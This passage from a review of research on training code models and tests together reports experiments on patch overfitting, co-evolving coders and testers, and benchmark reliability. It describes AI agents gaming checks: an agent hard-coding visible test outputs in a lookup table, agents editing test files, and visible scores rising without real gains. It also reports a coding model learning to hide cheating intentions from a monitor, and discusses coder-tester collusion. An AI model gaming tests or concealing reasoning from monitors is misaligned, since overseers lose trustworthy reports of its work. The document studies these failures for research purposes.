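In a shorter trial, a version with stronger training on the extra tasks and a weaker KL penalty had lowered the HumanEval score from 79.6% to 77.3%. So they chose cautious settings for the main experiment, with less weight on the extra tasks and a stronger KL penalty than the baseline. The accuracy figures below are for single attempts.

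| | Before training | Baseline, round 5 | Combined, round 5 | Combined, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pass rate | – | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| HumanEval | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Held-out MBPP | 63.4% | 63.6% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| KL divergence | – | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |

In the combined run, the training pass rate rose from 59.3% in round 1 to 69.6% in round 6, while HumanEval fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. The baseline's training pass rate was slightly higher in round 5, its last completed round, and its HumanEval score peaked at 81.6% in round 4. The extra tasks therefore brought no clear advantage, even on the training problems. The model didn't get better at repair either, fixing 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

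By round 5, the combined run's KL divergence was about 34 times the baseline's. Its programs also became much shorter. The average length of the sequences used in GRPO training fell from 185 tokens (pieces of text) in round 1 to 86 in round 6, while the baseline stayed near 180. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that training on the judging task's short answers led the adapter to write shorter programs. But that task had a very small weight, and most of the extra training used full programs as targets. Those programs may have been shorter than the ones the model usually wrote.

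They treat the KL divergence and the length as stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because the 2.6-point gap on HumanEval is only about four problems. The KL figures show that the extra training moved the model much further, but not that the movement was harmful. Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, since a policy can move a long way without its quality changing.

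The experiment also used only one small model and one random seed, so chance could explain the difference in accuracy. The combined run made more updates to the adapter, and no baseline run matched that number, so some of the harm could come from additional training of any kind. Because repair had 20 times the weight of judging, the results are weak evidence about a model that trains mainly as a judge.

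Most importantly, the reward for writing programs came from MBPP's own tests throughout and was never affected by the model's judgements, so it could not drift along with the policy. If the decline is real, the most likely explanation is that the roles interfered with each other because they shared weights. Batjargal and Tomuro propose giving each role its own adapter, which they had not seen anyone test for code generation.

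### Cured of drift, or wrong together?

Wang and colleagues regard co-evolution as a remedy for *distribution shift*, in which the policy's answers move away from those the reward model learned to judge. Retraining the reward model on recent answers closes that gap. But they warn that, without outside labels, the policy and reward model may settle into an "obfuscated equilibrium", where reward hacking continues but is harder to detect.

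So far, the evidence that retraining helps is stronger than the evidence that it leads to shared blind spots. Retraining reduced overoptimisation in Wolf's experiments, and frequent updates prevented a collapse in Cooper. The survey cites Wolf and colleagues to support its claim that policies and evaluators often converge on shared blind spots, yet their reward models generally moved closer to the gold model. It also cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Once training used the monitor's verdicts, the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. This is a clear case of disguise, but the monitor did not adapt to the policy in return.

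The retraining experiments could not properly test the warning, because their labels came from outside the policy and reward model being trained. Wolf and colleagues took labels from a gold model, and Cooper used known answers. URPO is a closer test because it combines the policy and the reward model in one system. Wang and colleagues report that its self-generated rewards alone often failed to produce a reliable judge, and that it still needed human preference data. The danger should be greatest when the reward comes from a model's own majority vote or its own tests, since an error can then enter both the answers and the labels.

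Wang and colleagues suggest regular contact with human preferences, or real competition between the policy and the reward model. APO, one competitive method, trains the reward model against the policy's latest answers without needing new human labels at every step. This restores the pressure to find faults that Hillis's parasites provided. But Hillis could check for certain whether a row was in order, while a reward model without fresh labels has little basis for distinguishing a new exploit from a real improvement.

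## 2025 to 2026: Language models repairing and evolving code against tests

GenProg edited code at random and had only the tests to indicate what a program should do. A language model can also read the bug report, recognise a familiar kind of function and write a plausible fix before running any test. This should make it less likely to settle on a wrong patch that happens to pass. But the model often writes the tests from the same report, so a misreading can end up in both the patch and the tests.

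### Patches and tests from the same model

Ahmed and colleagues at IBM measured how often patches that pass such tests are wrong. They used 449 *issues* (bug reports and feature requests) from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from open-source Python projects. It judges patches with hidden tests taken from the developers' own fixes. For each issue, a tool called Agentless wrote a patch and another called e-Otter++ wrote a test. Both tools used the same language model, and neither saw the hidden tests.

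With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) were wrong according to the benchmark. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) were wrong. Both rates are far below the 95% for GenProg's plausible patches in 2015, though the bugs and tests were different.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to fix the patches that had failed the generated test:

1. Run the test on the old code and the patched code. Stop if it fails on the old code and passes on the patched code.
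2. Otherwise, show the model the results and ask whether the patch or the test is at fault.
3. Have the model rewrite the one it blames.
4. Keep the new version if the pair scores higher. The score depends on whether the test fails on the old code, whether it passes on the patched code, and how many of the changed lines it runs.
5. Repeat up to 15 times.

With Claude, refinement produced 22 more patches that passed their generated tests, but 14 were wrong. One of the eight correct patches replaced a patch that had already been correct, and refinement broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five issues. With GPT-4o, 13 of 22 were wrong. The models had already failed once on these issues, which were probably harder than average, so refinement may not be the only reason for the high error rates. The models could have changed the tests, but Claude changed only the code in 18 of its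 22 cases.

One of the issues concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed a read-only JSON value as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, with Python's single quotes, instead of `{"foo": "bar"}`. The generated test checked exactly this example, and the first patch failed it. The refined patch passed by converting the value to JSON, but it displayed the field as empty if the conversion failed. The hidden test also included a value that can't be converted to JSON and required Django to display it in Python's notation, so the refined patch failed that test.

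The generated test had the right expected answer, but its only input could not distinguish the two behaviours. The issue text that Ahmed and colleagues quote doesn't mention values that can't be converted, so it isn't clear from that text alone how to display them.

### Hiding the tests, or revealing the developers' tests

If a model overfits by tailoring its code to a test, hiding the test might help. Ahmed and colleagues tried telling the model only whether the test had passed. They also tried removing extra information from the prompt, such as which line seemed to be at fault.

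| What the model received | Claude: patches that passed | Claude: wrong | GPT-4o: patches that passed | GPT-4o: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 22 | 14 | 22 | 13 |
| Pass or fail, with extra information | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

Fewer patches passed when the model had less information, but most that passed were still wrong. The samples are too small to show which setting had the lowest error rate.

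The researchers also replaced the generated tests with the developers' hidden ones. Claude's patches then passed these tests for 223 issues, and 13 of those patches (5.8%) were wrong. For GPT-4o, 22 of 194 (11.3%) were wrong. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the developers' tests were no longer held out, which left only the project's older tests as an independent check. Those older tests can catch a patch that breaks something else, but they would usually miss one that fixes the issue too narrowly.

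### Tests written by newer models

Both of these models are old by late 2026. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well 12 newer coding agents write tests. Its dataset has 619 issues, with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches that various models had written for them. Each agent wrote tests for an issue, and the researchers ran those tests on all of that issue's patches. The table shows three of the agents. The last column gives the share of issues for which the tests judged every patch correctly, failed on the original code, and passed on the developers' fix.

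| Agent's model | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

A perfect result is hard to achieve because each issue has an average of 133 patches, so the averages for single patches are more informative. The tests discriminate fairly well but are often invalid, meaning they require behavior that correct patches don't have. In one case, an agent wrote tests for a web server setting that lists network addresses. The tests rejected a correct patch because they required an error when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests required. They also accepted an incorrect patch because they didn't check the order of the addresses.

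If an agent produced equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches and these averages applied, up to 19% of the patches that passed GPT-5.6-sol's tests would be wrong, and up to 17% of those that passed Claude Opus 5's. These rates are close to the 21.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they don't show that progress has stalled, because Lu and colleagues left out issues that the agents they tried could consistently reproduce. The patches also came from many models, so the results don't measure how often a model's tests accept that model's own mistakes.

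All these figures depend on the official tests, which have faults of their own. *SWE-ABS* (2026) took 11,041 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests and ran them against stronger tests, which rejected 19.8% of them. In one example, the original test tried only text passwords, so it accepted 25 patches that failed on other kinds of input. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI audit of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that made the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions.

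Some of the patches Ahmed and colleagues counted as wrong may therefore be right, and some they counted as right may be wrong. Lu and colleagues reduced this problem by removing issues whose official tests were too weak or too specific. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, but wrong patches can pass weak tests, so more than 3% of the patches may be wrong. OpenAI also found that, for some tasks, the models it tried could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the problem from memory.

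### Letting patches and tests revise each other

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Tests*, argue that a repair system should treat its tests as provisional, since tests written from an issue may be wrong. Their system, Agent-CoEvo, evolves ten patches and up to ten tests together:

1. A language model locates the likely fault, then writes the first patches and tests.
2. The system discards any test that passes on the original code, because a test of the bug should fail there.
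3. It runs every patch on every test. A patch's score is the number of tests it passes multiplied by the number of patches with exactly the same results, including itself.
4. A test's score is the sum of the scores of the patches that pass it.
5. The best patch and the best test survive. The model writes the rest of the next generation by combining the ideas in pairs of high-scoring patches or tests.
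6. After up to five rounds, the system returns the best patch and the best test.

These tests score when patches pass them, whereas Hillis's parasites scored by making networks fail. This protects the system from absurd tests. For example, a test that expects 100 as the median of 6, 2 and 8 scores nothing if no patch returns 100. However, it also favors mistakes that many patches share.

Suppose the original median program returns the second number, and the model writes four patches. Three compute min(b, max(a, c)), which is wrong when the second number is the smallest, and the fourth computes the median. Both tests below are valid and fail on the original program, so step 2 keeps them.

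| Patch | median(5, 9, 7) = 7 | median(6, 2, 8) = 6 | Score of each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(b, max(a, c)), three copies | pass | fail | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| the median | pass | pass | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| **Test's score** | 11 | 2 | |

The wrong patches score higher than the correct one, and the test that exposes them gets the lower score. A later round could reverse this if more correct patches appeared. But the scoring rule favours agreement, so when patches share a mistake, it has the same weakness as the voting in Smith's experiment.

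Agent-CoEvo did improve the results. Li and colleagues ran it with the language model DeepSeek-V3 on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the same family of benchmarks. It resolved 33.7% of the issues after one round and 41.3% after five, a gain of 23 issues. On 276 of the issues, they also checked whether its tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix. The tests' success rate rose from 42.4% to 46.4%. The average cost per issue rose from $0.32 to $1.11.

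After three rounds, the full system resolved 39.3% of the issues. It resolved 33.3% without the evolving tests, and 33.7% with them but without combining patches or tests into new ones. Both parts therefore seem to matter, though Li and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. Comparisons with other repair systems are less reliable, because those scores come from earlier reports and many of the systems used different language models.

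If the hidden tests check the behaviour in question, they can catch a misreading that the patches and the evolved tests share. But the published results count such an issue only as unresolved, which could equally mean that the system never found a patch that passed its own tests. They don't include the number of final patches that passed the evolved tests but failed the hidden ones, which is the figure that Ahmed and colleagues measured. The results therefore show that co-evolution resolved more issues, but not whether it made passing the system's own tests a more reliable sign of correctness.

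Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bug in the SymPy mathematics library that produced a finite list of solutions for a system with infinitely many. In the second round, one evolved test still expected the wrong output, while another expected the correct error message. The next test combined the two and expected the error throughout. However, the issue text already included a proposed fix and tests for that error, and one of the second-round patches made the same one-line change as the proposed fix. The example is therefore weak evidence that co-evolution can discover the intended behaviour when the issue doesn't state it.

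### Stronger models on larger programs

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write whole programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Each of the 30 tasks came with a written specification and visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification already required. The researchers measured the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

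Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the hidden tests separated stronger models from weaker ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though even the strongest models had one. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

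In one SQL database, commands for selecting, joining and grouping data each worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't handle columns that came from a join. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Tests that leave out a kind of input can also miss faults, even when people guide the work. A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed a standard suite of over 900 programs. It still accepted invalid code, such as a call that passes three values to a function that takes two, because the suite contained only valid programs.

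Zhao and colleagues call the entire gap reward hacking, but some of it may arise because tests of combined features are harder. A weak programmer who had never seen the visible tests would also find it easier to implement one feature than to make several work together. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely moved for several other tasks. The added tests evidently helped when the agent could write the program but had lacked information about what to check.

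### Overfitting and tampering

The SQL program overfit even though the agent worked as intended, writing code for each feature and running it against the tests. At the other extreme, an agent working on the C compiler task wrote a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but it selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

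Such deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*, while failures to combine features were common. Agents can also tamper with the tests, which *EvilGenie* (2025) checks for separately by detecting edits to the test files. Locking those files would prevent this, but the lookup table and the SQL program would still pass.

### More search against the same score

The earlier repair studies had not isolated the effect of a longer search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tracks that effect in agents that repeatedly rewrite code to raise a visible score. The researchers also scored the code on a more realistic evaluation that the agents couldn't see. They tested three leading models on speeding up *kernels*, which are small programs that run on graphics chips, and on improving solutions to programming-contest problems that have no perfect answer.

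The visible score improved without any real improvement in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the contest runs. The share of runs that failed this way rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Part of this rise may be because a run counts as a failure only if its visible score has improved, and more runs will have improved theirs by step 100. But if the gains had mostly been real, the failure rate would not have risen so far.

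Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the kernel failures by about 17 to 19 points in some cases. It didn't consistently help on the contest problems and sometimes made the results worse. *SpecBench* also found that longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden tests, and in several settings the gap grew.

Across these results, a model that understands the task better tends to overfit less, but a longer search for a higher visible score gives any model more chances to overfit.

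### What evolutionary searches change

Many of these systems are direct successors of genetic improvement, with a language model making the edits. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 rounds. Six of the tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles, and ten came from programming contests.

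The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that added an outside library, made the program more efficient or changed its basic structure were more likely to raise the score, but were much less common. A median of about 30% of the lines added in a run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, typically five rounds before. This resembles the cycling seen in competitive co-evolution, but here the tests didn't change, so no opponent was driving the repetition.

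Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the progress on the mathematical tasks came from tuning numbers. They took programs from the middle of the runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 trials each. For 13 of the 15 programs they compared, the result matched or beat the best score from the entire run. In one geometry task, the full search reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program from the same run reached 0.886.

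In a task such as packing circles, the score directly measures the goal, so tuning can produce a real improvement. In the programming contests, the visible score covers only the public test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of the contest results on the private cases, and two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, two systems improved their public scores, but on the private cases one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610. Each system had too few problems for these figures to show which one overfits least.

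### Selecting on scores that the agent cannot see

One way to limit this kind of overfitting is to show the agent one score and use another to choose between agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used this method to improve an agent's own code. The agent worked on each task using a public score. A second agent then rewrote the first one's code, changing, for example, how it searched or what it remembered, and the system kept the rewrite only if the new agent did better on private data. The agent's language model stayed the same. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

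Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. Each agent saw only how fast a kernel ran in isolation. The researchers put the finished kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent's gains failed this check in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

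This is a drop from 21 failures to 12 in a small sample, and the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites had caused it. One change was an instruction reminding the model that private data would decide its score. The second agent also saw the private scores after every rewrite, so it could have overfitted to them. To check for this, Srikanth and colleagues tested the final agent on four other benchmarks that had not influenced the search, and it matched or beat the human-developed agent on all four.

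## 2025 to 2026: Training coder and tester with a trusted reference

The coding agents in the previous section rewrote programs and tests but mostly left the underlying language model unchanged. From 2025, researchers also trained models to write both, so that what a model learned on one problem could carry over to others. Most of these projects kept a trusted reference, either tests or a solution, but used it in different ways.

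### How CURE scores programs and tests

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to play both roles. Their method, CURE, used about 4,500 programming-contest problems, each with some *ground-truth* tests whose answers they took to be right. Training works like this:

1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a problem. When it writes a test, it sees only the problem, not the programs.
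2. The system runs every program on every test, including the ground-truth tests, and records the results in a table.
3. A program scores one point for each ground-truth test it passes. The generated tests don't affect its score.
4. The system counts a program as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests, and as wrong otherwise.
5. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test scores one point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses one point for each wrong program that passes it.
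6. Reinforcement learning updates the model on the programs and then on the tests, and the cycle repeats.

A simpler rule would give a test one point whenever all the correct programs pass it. The table compares the two rules on four median programs. Two are correct. The other two are min(b, max(a, c)) and the program that returns the second number.

| Generated test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | CURE's reward | Simple reward |
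|---|---|---|---|---|
| median(1, 2, 3) = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| median(5, 9, 7) = 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| median(6, 2, 8) = 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| median(6, 2, 8) = 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| median(6, 2, 8) = 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the simple rule, the first three tests get the same reward. A model is most likely to get the answer right on an easy input, so training under this rule pushes it towards trivial tests that every program passes, whereas CURE gives such tests no reward.

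CURE also distinguishes between the two invalid tests. Every program fails the test that expects 100, so it doesn't change their ranking. The test that expects 2 gives the wrong programs a point that the correct ones don't get.

The rule needs at least one correct program in the batch. If all 16 are wrong, it can't detect invalid tests, and the absurd test scores highest because every program fails it. It is unclear from the published description whether CURE skips such problems.

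### When more tests help

After training, the model can write several programs and tests for a new problem and choose the program that passes the most tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues worked out when this selects a correct program. Their condition uses three probabilities:

- *p_u* is the probability that a generated test is valid.
- *p_01* is the probability that a wrong program passes a valid test.
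- *p_00* is the probability that a wrong program passes an invalid test.

In the last two, the first digit shows whether the program is right (1) or wrong (0), and the second shows the same for the test. A correct program is assumed to pass every valid test and fail every invalid one.

Now compare a correct program with a wrong one on a single test. The correct program gains a point on its rival if the test is valid and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). The wrong program gains a point if the test is invalid and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. Otherwise they tie. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

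μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

If μ is positive, the correct program's lead tends to grow with each test. The chance that the correct program fails to finish ahead after m independent tests is at most e^(−μ²m/8), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. If μ is negative, the wrong program's lead tends to grow instead.

Setting μ above zero and solving for p_u gives the test accuracy needed:

p_u > p_00 ÷ (1 − p_01 + p_00).

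Wang, Yang and colleagues measured the two error rates after training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each reward. The last row follows from the formula.

| | CURE's reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program passes a valid test (p_01) | 36.5% | 42.2% |
| Wrong program passes an invalid test (p_00) | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Test accuracy needed for μ > 0 | 12.5% | 20.3% |

At these rates, the tests could help even if most of them were invalid, because a wrong program rarely gives the same wrong answer as an invalid test. But a small μ requires many tests. Before training, 27.8% of the model's tests on the LiveBench benchmark were valid. At that accuracy, μ would be 0.11 with CURE's error rates and 0.05 with those of the simple reward, so the simple reward would need about four times as many tests for the same guarantee.

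The thresholds also vary with the problems. Only 7.2% of the tests that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct wrote for CodeForces contest problems were valid, which is below both thresholds. Using these tests to choose among 16 programs still raised the model's accuracy from 6.7% to 9.1%, presumably because the invalid tests on those problems seldom agreed with the wrong programs.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a stricter condition that doesn't require knowing p_00. They count every invalid test against the correct program, which amounts to setting p_00 to 1. With p_01 at 36.5%, more than 61% of the tests would have to be valid to meet this condition.

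### When more tests make selection worse

If the coder and the tester misinterpret a problem in the same way, p_00 rises. Suppose the task is to return "the middle number" of three, and the model interprets this as the number in the middle position. The program it writes as coder returns the second number, and the test it writes as tester expects 2 for the input 6, 2, 8, so the wrong program passes the invalid test.

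The table shows the effect when 40% of tests are valid and p_01 stays at 36.5%. The last two columns give the approximate chance that the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one.

| p_00 | μ | With 16 tests | With 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | +0.20 | 91% | over 99% |
| 42.3% | 0 | 43% | 47% |
| 60% | −0.11 | 24% | 8% |

In the last row, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely. When μ is positive, the exponential formula gives a very loose lower bound on the chance of success. In the first row, with 16 tests, it guarantees only an 8% chance, although the actual chance under the same assumptions is 91%.

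Problems with yes-or-no answers are especially risky. They have only one possible wrong answer, so an invalid test expects that answer and every program that is wrong on that input passes. If a wrong program is wrong equally often on the inputs of valid and invalid tests, μ is positive only when more than half the tests are valid. Wang, Yang and colleagues list two-answer problems, ambiguous wording and inaccurate tests as cases where selection can fail.

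The proof also assumes that the tests are independent. This is reasonable for one problem and a fixed pair of programs, since the model writes each test separately. But μ then applies only to that problem and pair, while the measured error rates are averages over many. Suppose μ is +0.5 on the 80% of problems the model understands and −0.5 on the rest, which it misreads. More tests would push the success rate towards 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The overall rate would level off at 80%, even though the average μ is +0.3, which would make success nearly certain with enough tests if it held for every problem.

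Asking for more tests from the same model can't fix this. In the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn that shared models and shared context can correlate errors, and that agreement may preserve a misunderstanding. Tests from a different model might help. When a 4-billion-parameter CURE model wrote the tests used to choose among GPT-4o-mini's programs, selection was 5.5 points more accurate on average than with GPT-4o-mini's own tests. However, the CURE model was specially trained to write tests, so the gain may have had little to do with using a different model.

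### What CURE trusted

CURE trains "without any ground-truth code", but it uses ground-truth tests. These tests supply the coder's entire reward and determine which programs count as correct when the system scores the tester. Liang and colleagues also point out that training without a reference solution can still rely on another kind of reference.

With this supervision, the share of valid tests rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points for single programs and by 9.0 points when the model chose among 16 programs using 16 of its own tests. Training only the coder did not make the model's tests more accurate.

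In a separate "label-free" experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using tests written by the 4-billion-parameter CURE model in place of ground-truth tests. After 150 steps, the gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests.

But the tester in this experiment had already learned from ground-truth tests and did not change during the run. About 85% of its tests on LiveBench were valid, up from 37% before its CURE training. The experiment shows that a tester trained with trusted answers can supply useful rewards for a while, but not that a coder and tester could improve together from the start without such answers. The researchers left that to future work, and systems such as ZeroCoder later attempted it. The run also lasted only 150 steps, which is too short to show much about longer training. In the Cooper experiments, the collapse under a fixed reward model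 began only after about 120 steps.

### Code-A1: two models with opposed rewards

In CURE, generated tests never affect the coder's reward. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, used them to train the coder directly, with a reference solution to keep the answers right. The coder and tester start as copies of the same model but have separate weights. For each problem:

1. The coder writes eight programs.
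2. The tester reads each program and writes eight suites of five tests aimed at its weaknesses.
3. The system runs the reference solution on every test input. If the tester predicted the wrong answer, the system substitutes the reference solution's answer and keeps the test. It discards duplicates and tests that can't run.
4. It runs the programs on the new tests and on old tests from a store of past failures, called the Mistake Book.
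5. The coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the old and new tests.
6. The tester's reward combines validity with difficulty:

reward = α × share of valid tests + (1 − α) × (old pass rate − new pass rate + 1) ÷ 2.

A test whose answer needed correcting counts as invalid here. Suppose a program passes 80% of the old tests and 50% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The difficulty score is (0.8 − 0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65. With α at 0.5, the tester receives 0.725 and the coder receives 0.65. If the program passed all the new tests, the coder's reward would rise to 0.9 and the tester's would fall to 0.6.

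The Mistake Book resembles the archives of old opponents in earlier co-evolution, but it doesn't keep tests permanently. Each failure adds one to a test's count, each pass subtracts one, and the system deletes the test when the count reaches zero. Without the Mistake Book, the smallest coder's average score on three benchmarks fell from 56.95% to 55.78%. The tester barely changed, which fits the idea that the old tests mainly keep the coder from forgetting.

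Wang, Yan and colleagues also varied the weight α. They scored the tester by multiplying the share of its tests that were valid by the share of planted bugs they caught. With α at 0.5, the smallest tester scored 7.14. With α at 0, when only difficulty counted, training became unstable and the score fell to 3.94. With α at 1, the tester wrote trivial tests, so the coder received high rewards without learning as much.

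### How much the reference solution contributed

Even after training, the testers often got the answers wrong. On a benchmark of real-world functions, about 27% of the smallest tester's tests were valid, compared with about 37% of the largest one's. Accuracy may have differed on the training problems, but figures this low suggest that training relied heavily on the reference solution.

In another experiment that supports this, Wang, Yan and colleagues had the tester write only inputs and took all the answers from the reference solution. The coder's average fell only from 56.95% to 56.59%, so it hardly needed the tester's predicted answers. Predicting answers was useful practice for the tester, though, because its accuracy dropped to about 11% without it.

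The researchers also compared Code-A1 with training on the dataset's existing tests, which they describe as human-written. They tried both the full method and a version that used the finished tester's tests as a fixed suite. These are the average scores of the smallest coder, with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Source of the coder's training tests | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 51.21% |
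| "Human" tests | 56.23% |
| Fixed suite from the Code-A1 tester | 56.75% |
| Code-A1, both models training together | 56.95% |

The fixed suite beat the "human" tests by about half a point, and training the two models together added another 0.2. With larger models, the full method beat the "human" tests by 1.0 point at 3 billion parameters and 0.35 at 7 billion. Chance differences between training runs could account for some of these small margins.

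The label "human" is also doubtful. The problems came from the KodCode collection, and *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that KodCode's creators had GPT-4o generate both the solutions and the tests, then check them. If so, the experiment compared two kinds of machine-written tests, and the reference solutions were machine-written too. Those solutions still came from outside the training loop, but their quality depended on how well KodCode's checks worked.

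### Can one model play both sides?

Wang, Yan and colleagues separated the two models to prevent *collusion*. They argue that if one model plays both roles and can see its own programs when writing tests, it may write easy tests, because the reward it gains as coder makes up for the reward it loses as tester. Hiding the programs from the tester could prevent this, but the tests would then be less targeted.

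The paper assumes this problem instead of demonstrating it. The researchers cite earlier work on models that tamper with their rewards, but they ran their own single-model comparison only with the programs hidden. The average scores for the smallest coder show the missing case:

| | Programs hidden from tester | Programs visible to tester |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 55.88% | Not tested |
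| Two separate models | 55.00% | 56.95% |

When the tester could not see the programs, two models did slightly worse than one, so separation alone did not help. Letting a separate tester see the programs raised the score by almost two points. These results don't show whether a single model shown the programs would have gained as much or colluded.

The argument also depends on how training assigns credit. If each test suite receives only the tester's reward, an easy suite still scores lower than the others in its GRPO group, and the coder's success doesn't directly reinforce it. Collusion could arise if the system added the two rewards together, or less directly through the shared weights. A coder might also learn to write programs that mislead the tester into checking the wrong things, even if the two were separate models.

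Xu and colleagues found another way to let one model see its own programs. Their method scores programs only on the dataset's tests, so the coder gains nothing when the generated tests are easy. The tester trains in two stages. At first, it earns a point for any test that agrees with the reference solution and doesn't copy an example from the problem. Once about 75% of its tests succeed, a test must also expose a particular wrong program to earn the point. Starting with the second rule gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost no rewards to learn from.

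The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of problems from the TACO collection in one attempt, compared with 18.9% for a version trained to imitate checked examples. When the models chose among 16 programs using their own tests, these scores rose to 35.4% and 27.3%. One model can therefore learn both roles while seeing the programs it tests, at least when trusted tests score the coder. Sharing weights may still cause other problems, such as the interference that Batjargal and Tomuro suspected in their single-adapter experiment.

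Separate weights don't prevent shared misunderstandings either. Code-A1's coder and tester begin as identical copies, so they may misread a problem in the same way. The reference solution corrects the resulting answers during training, but nothing corrects them when the two models work on a new problem without it.

### Other ways to train on generated tests

In *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) also trained two separate models against each other. Their method, UTRL, uses a reference solution to discard invalid tests instead of correcting them. The coder's reward is the share of the remaining tests that it passes.

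The tester's reward combines the share of programs it catches with the share of its tests that are valid. For example, if three of a suite's five tests are valid and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, the suite catches two thirds of the programs. A tester could get a perfect validity score by writing one trivial test, so UTRL sets a minimum number of tests. If the minimum is ten, a single valid test gets only a tenth of the full validity score.

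*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained only the tester, using buggy programs supplied by GPT-4o-mini. Once the tester could expose a program's bug, the system sampled more programs until it found one that passed the tester's latest test but failed the human-written tests, or until it reached a limit on attempts. This gave the tester harder bugs as it improved, somewhat as evolving networks gave Hillis's parasites harder targets.

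Ruan, Jiang and colleagues trained only the coder. Before training, a language model repeatedly wrote new tests after seeing how a varied set of programs had performed on the old ones. This produced a fixed collection of about 22,000 problems with tests.

| | UTRL | ATGen | EvolveCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of expected answers | Tester, checked by a reference solution | Tester, checked by a reference solution | A language model, with no reference solution to check it |
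| Shared weights | No, two models trained in turn | No, only the tester trains | No, only the coder trains |
| Tester's reward | Catching wrong programs and writing valid tests | Correct answers, exposing bugs and correct format | None, but a filter selects the tests |
| Held-out result | Tests improved program selection 3.1 times as much as the untrained tester's | Selected programs were correct 35.0% of the time, against 38.3% with human tests | Coder's average score rose from 44.8% to 49.0% |

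The results come from different models and problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. UTRL's coder did about as well as one trained on ground-truth tests.

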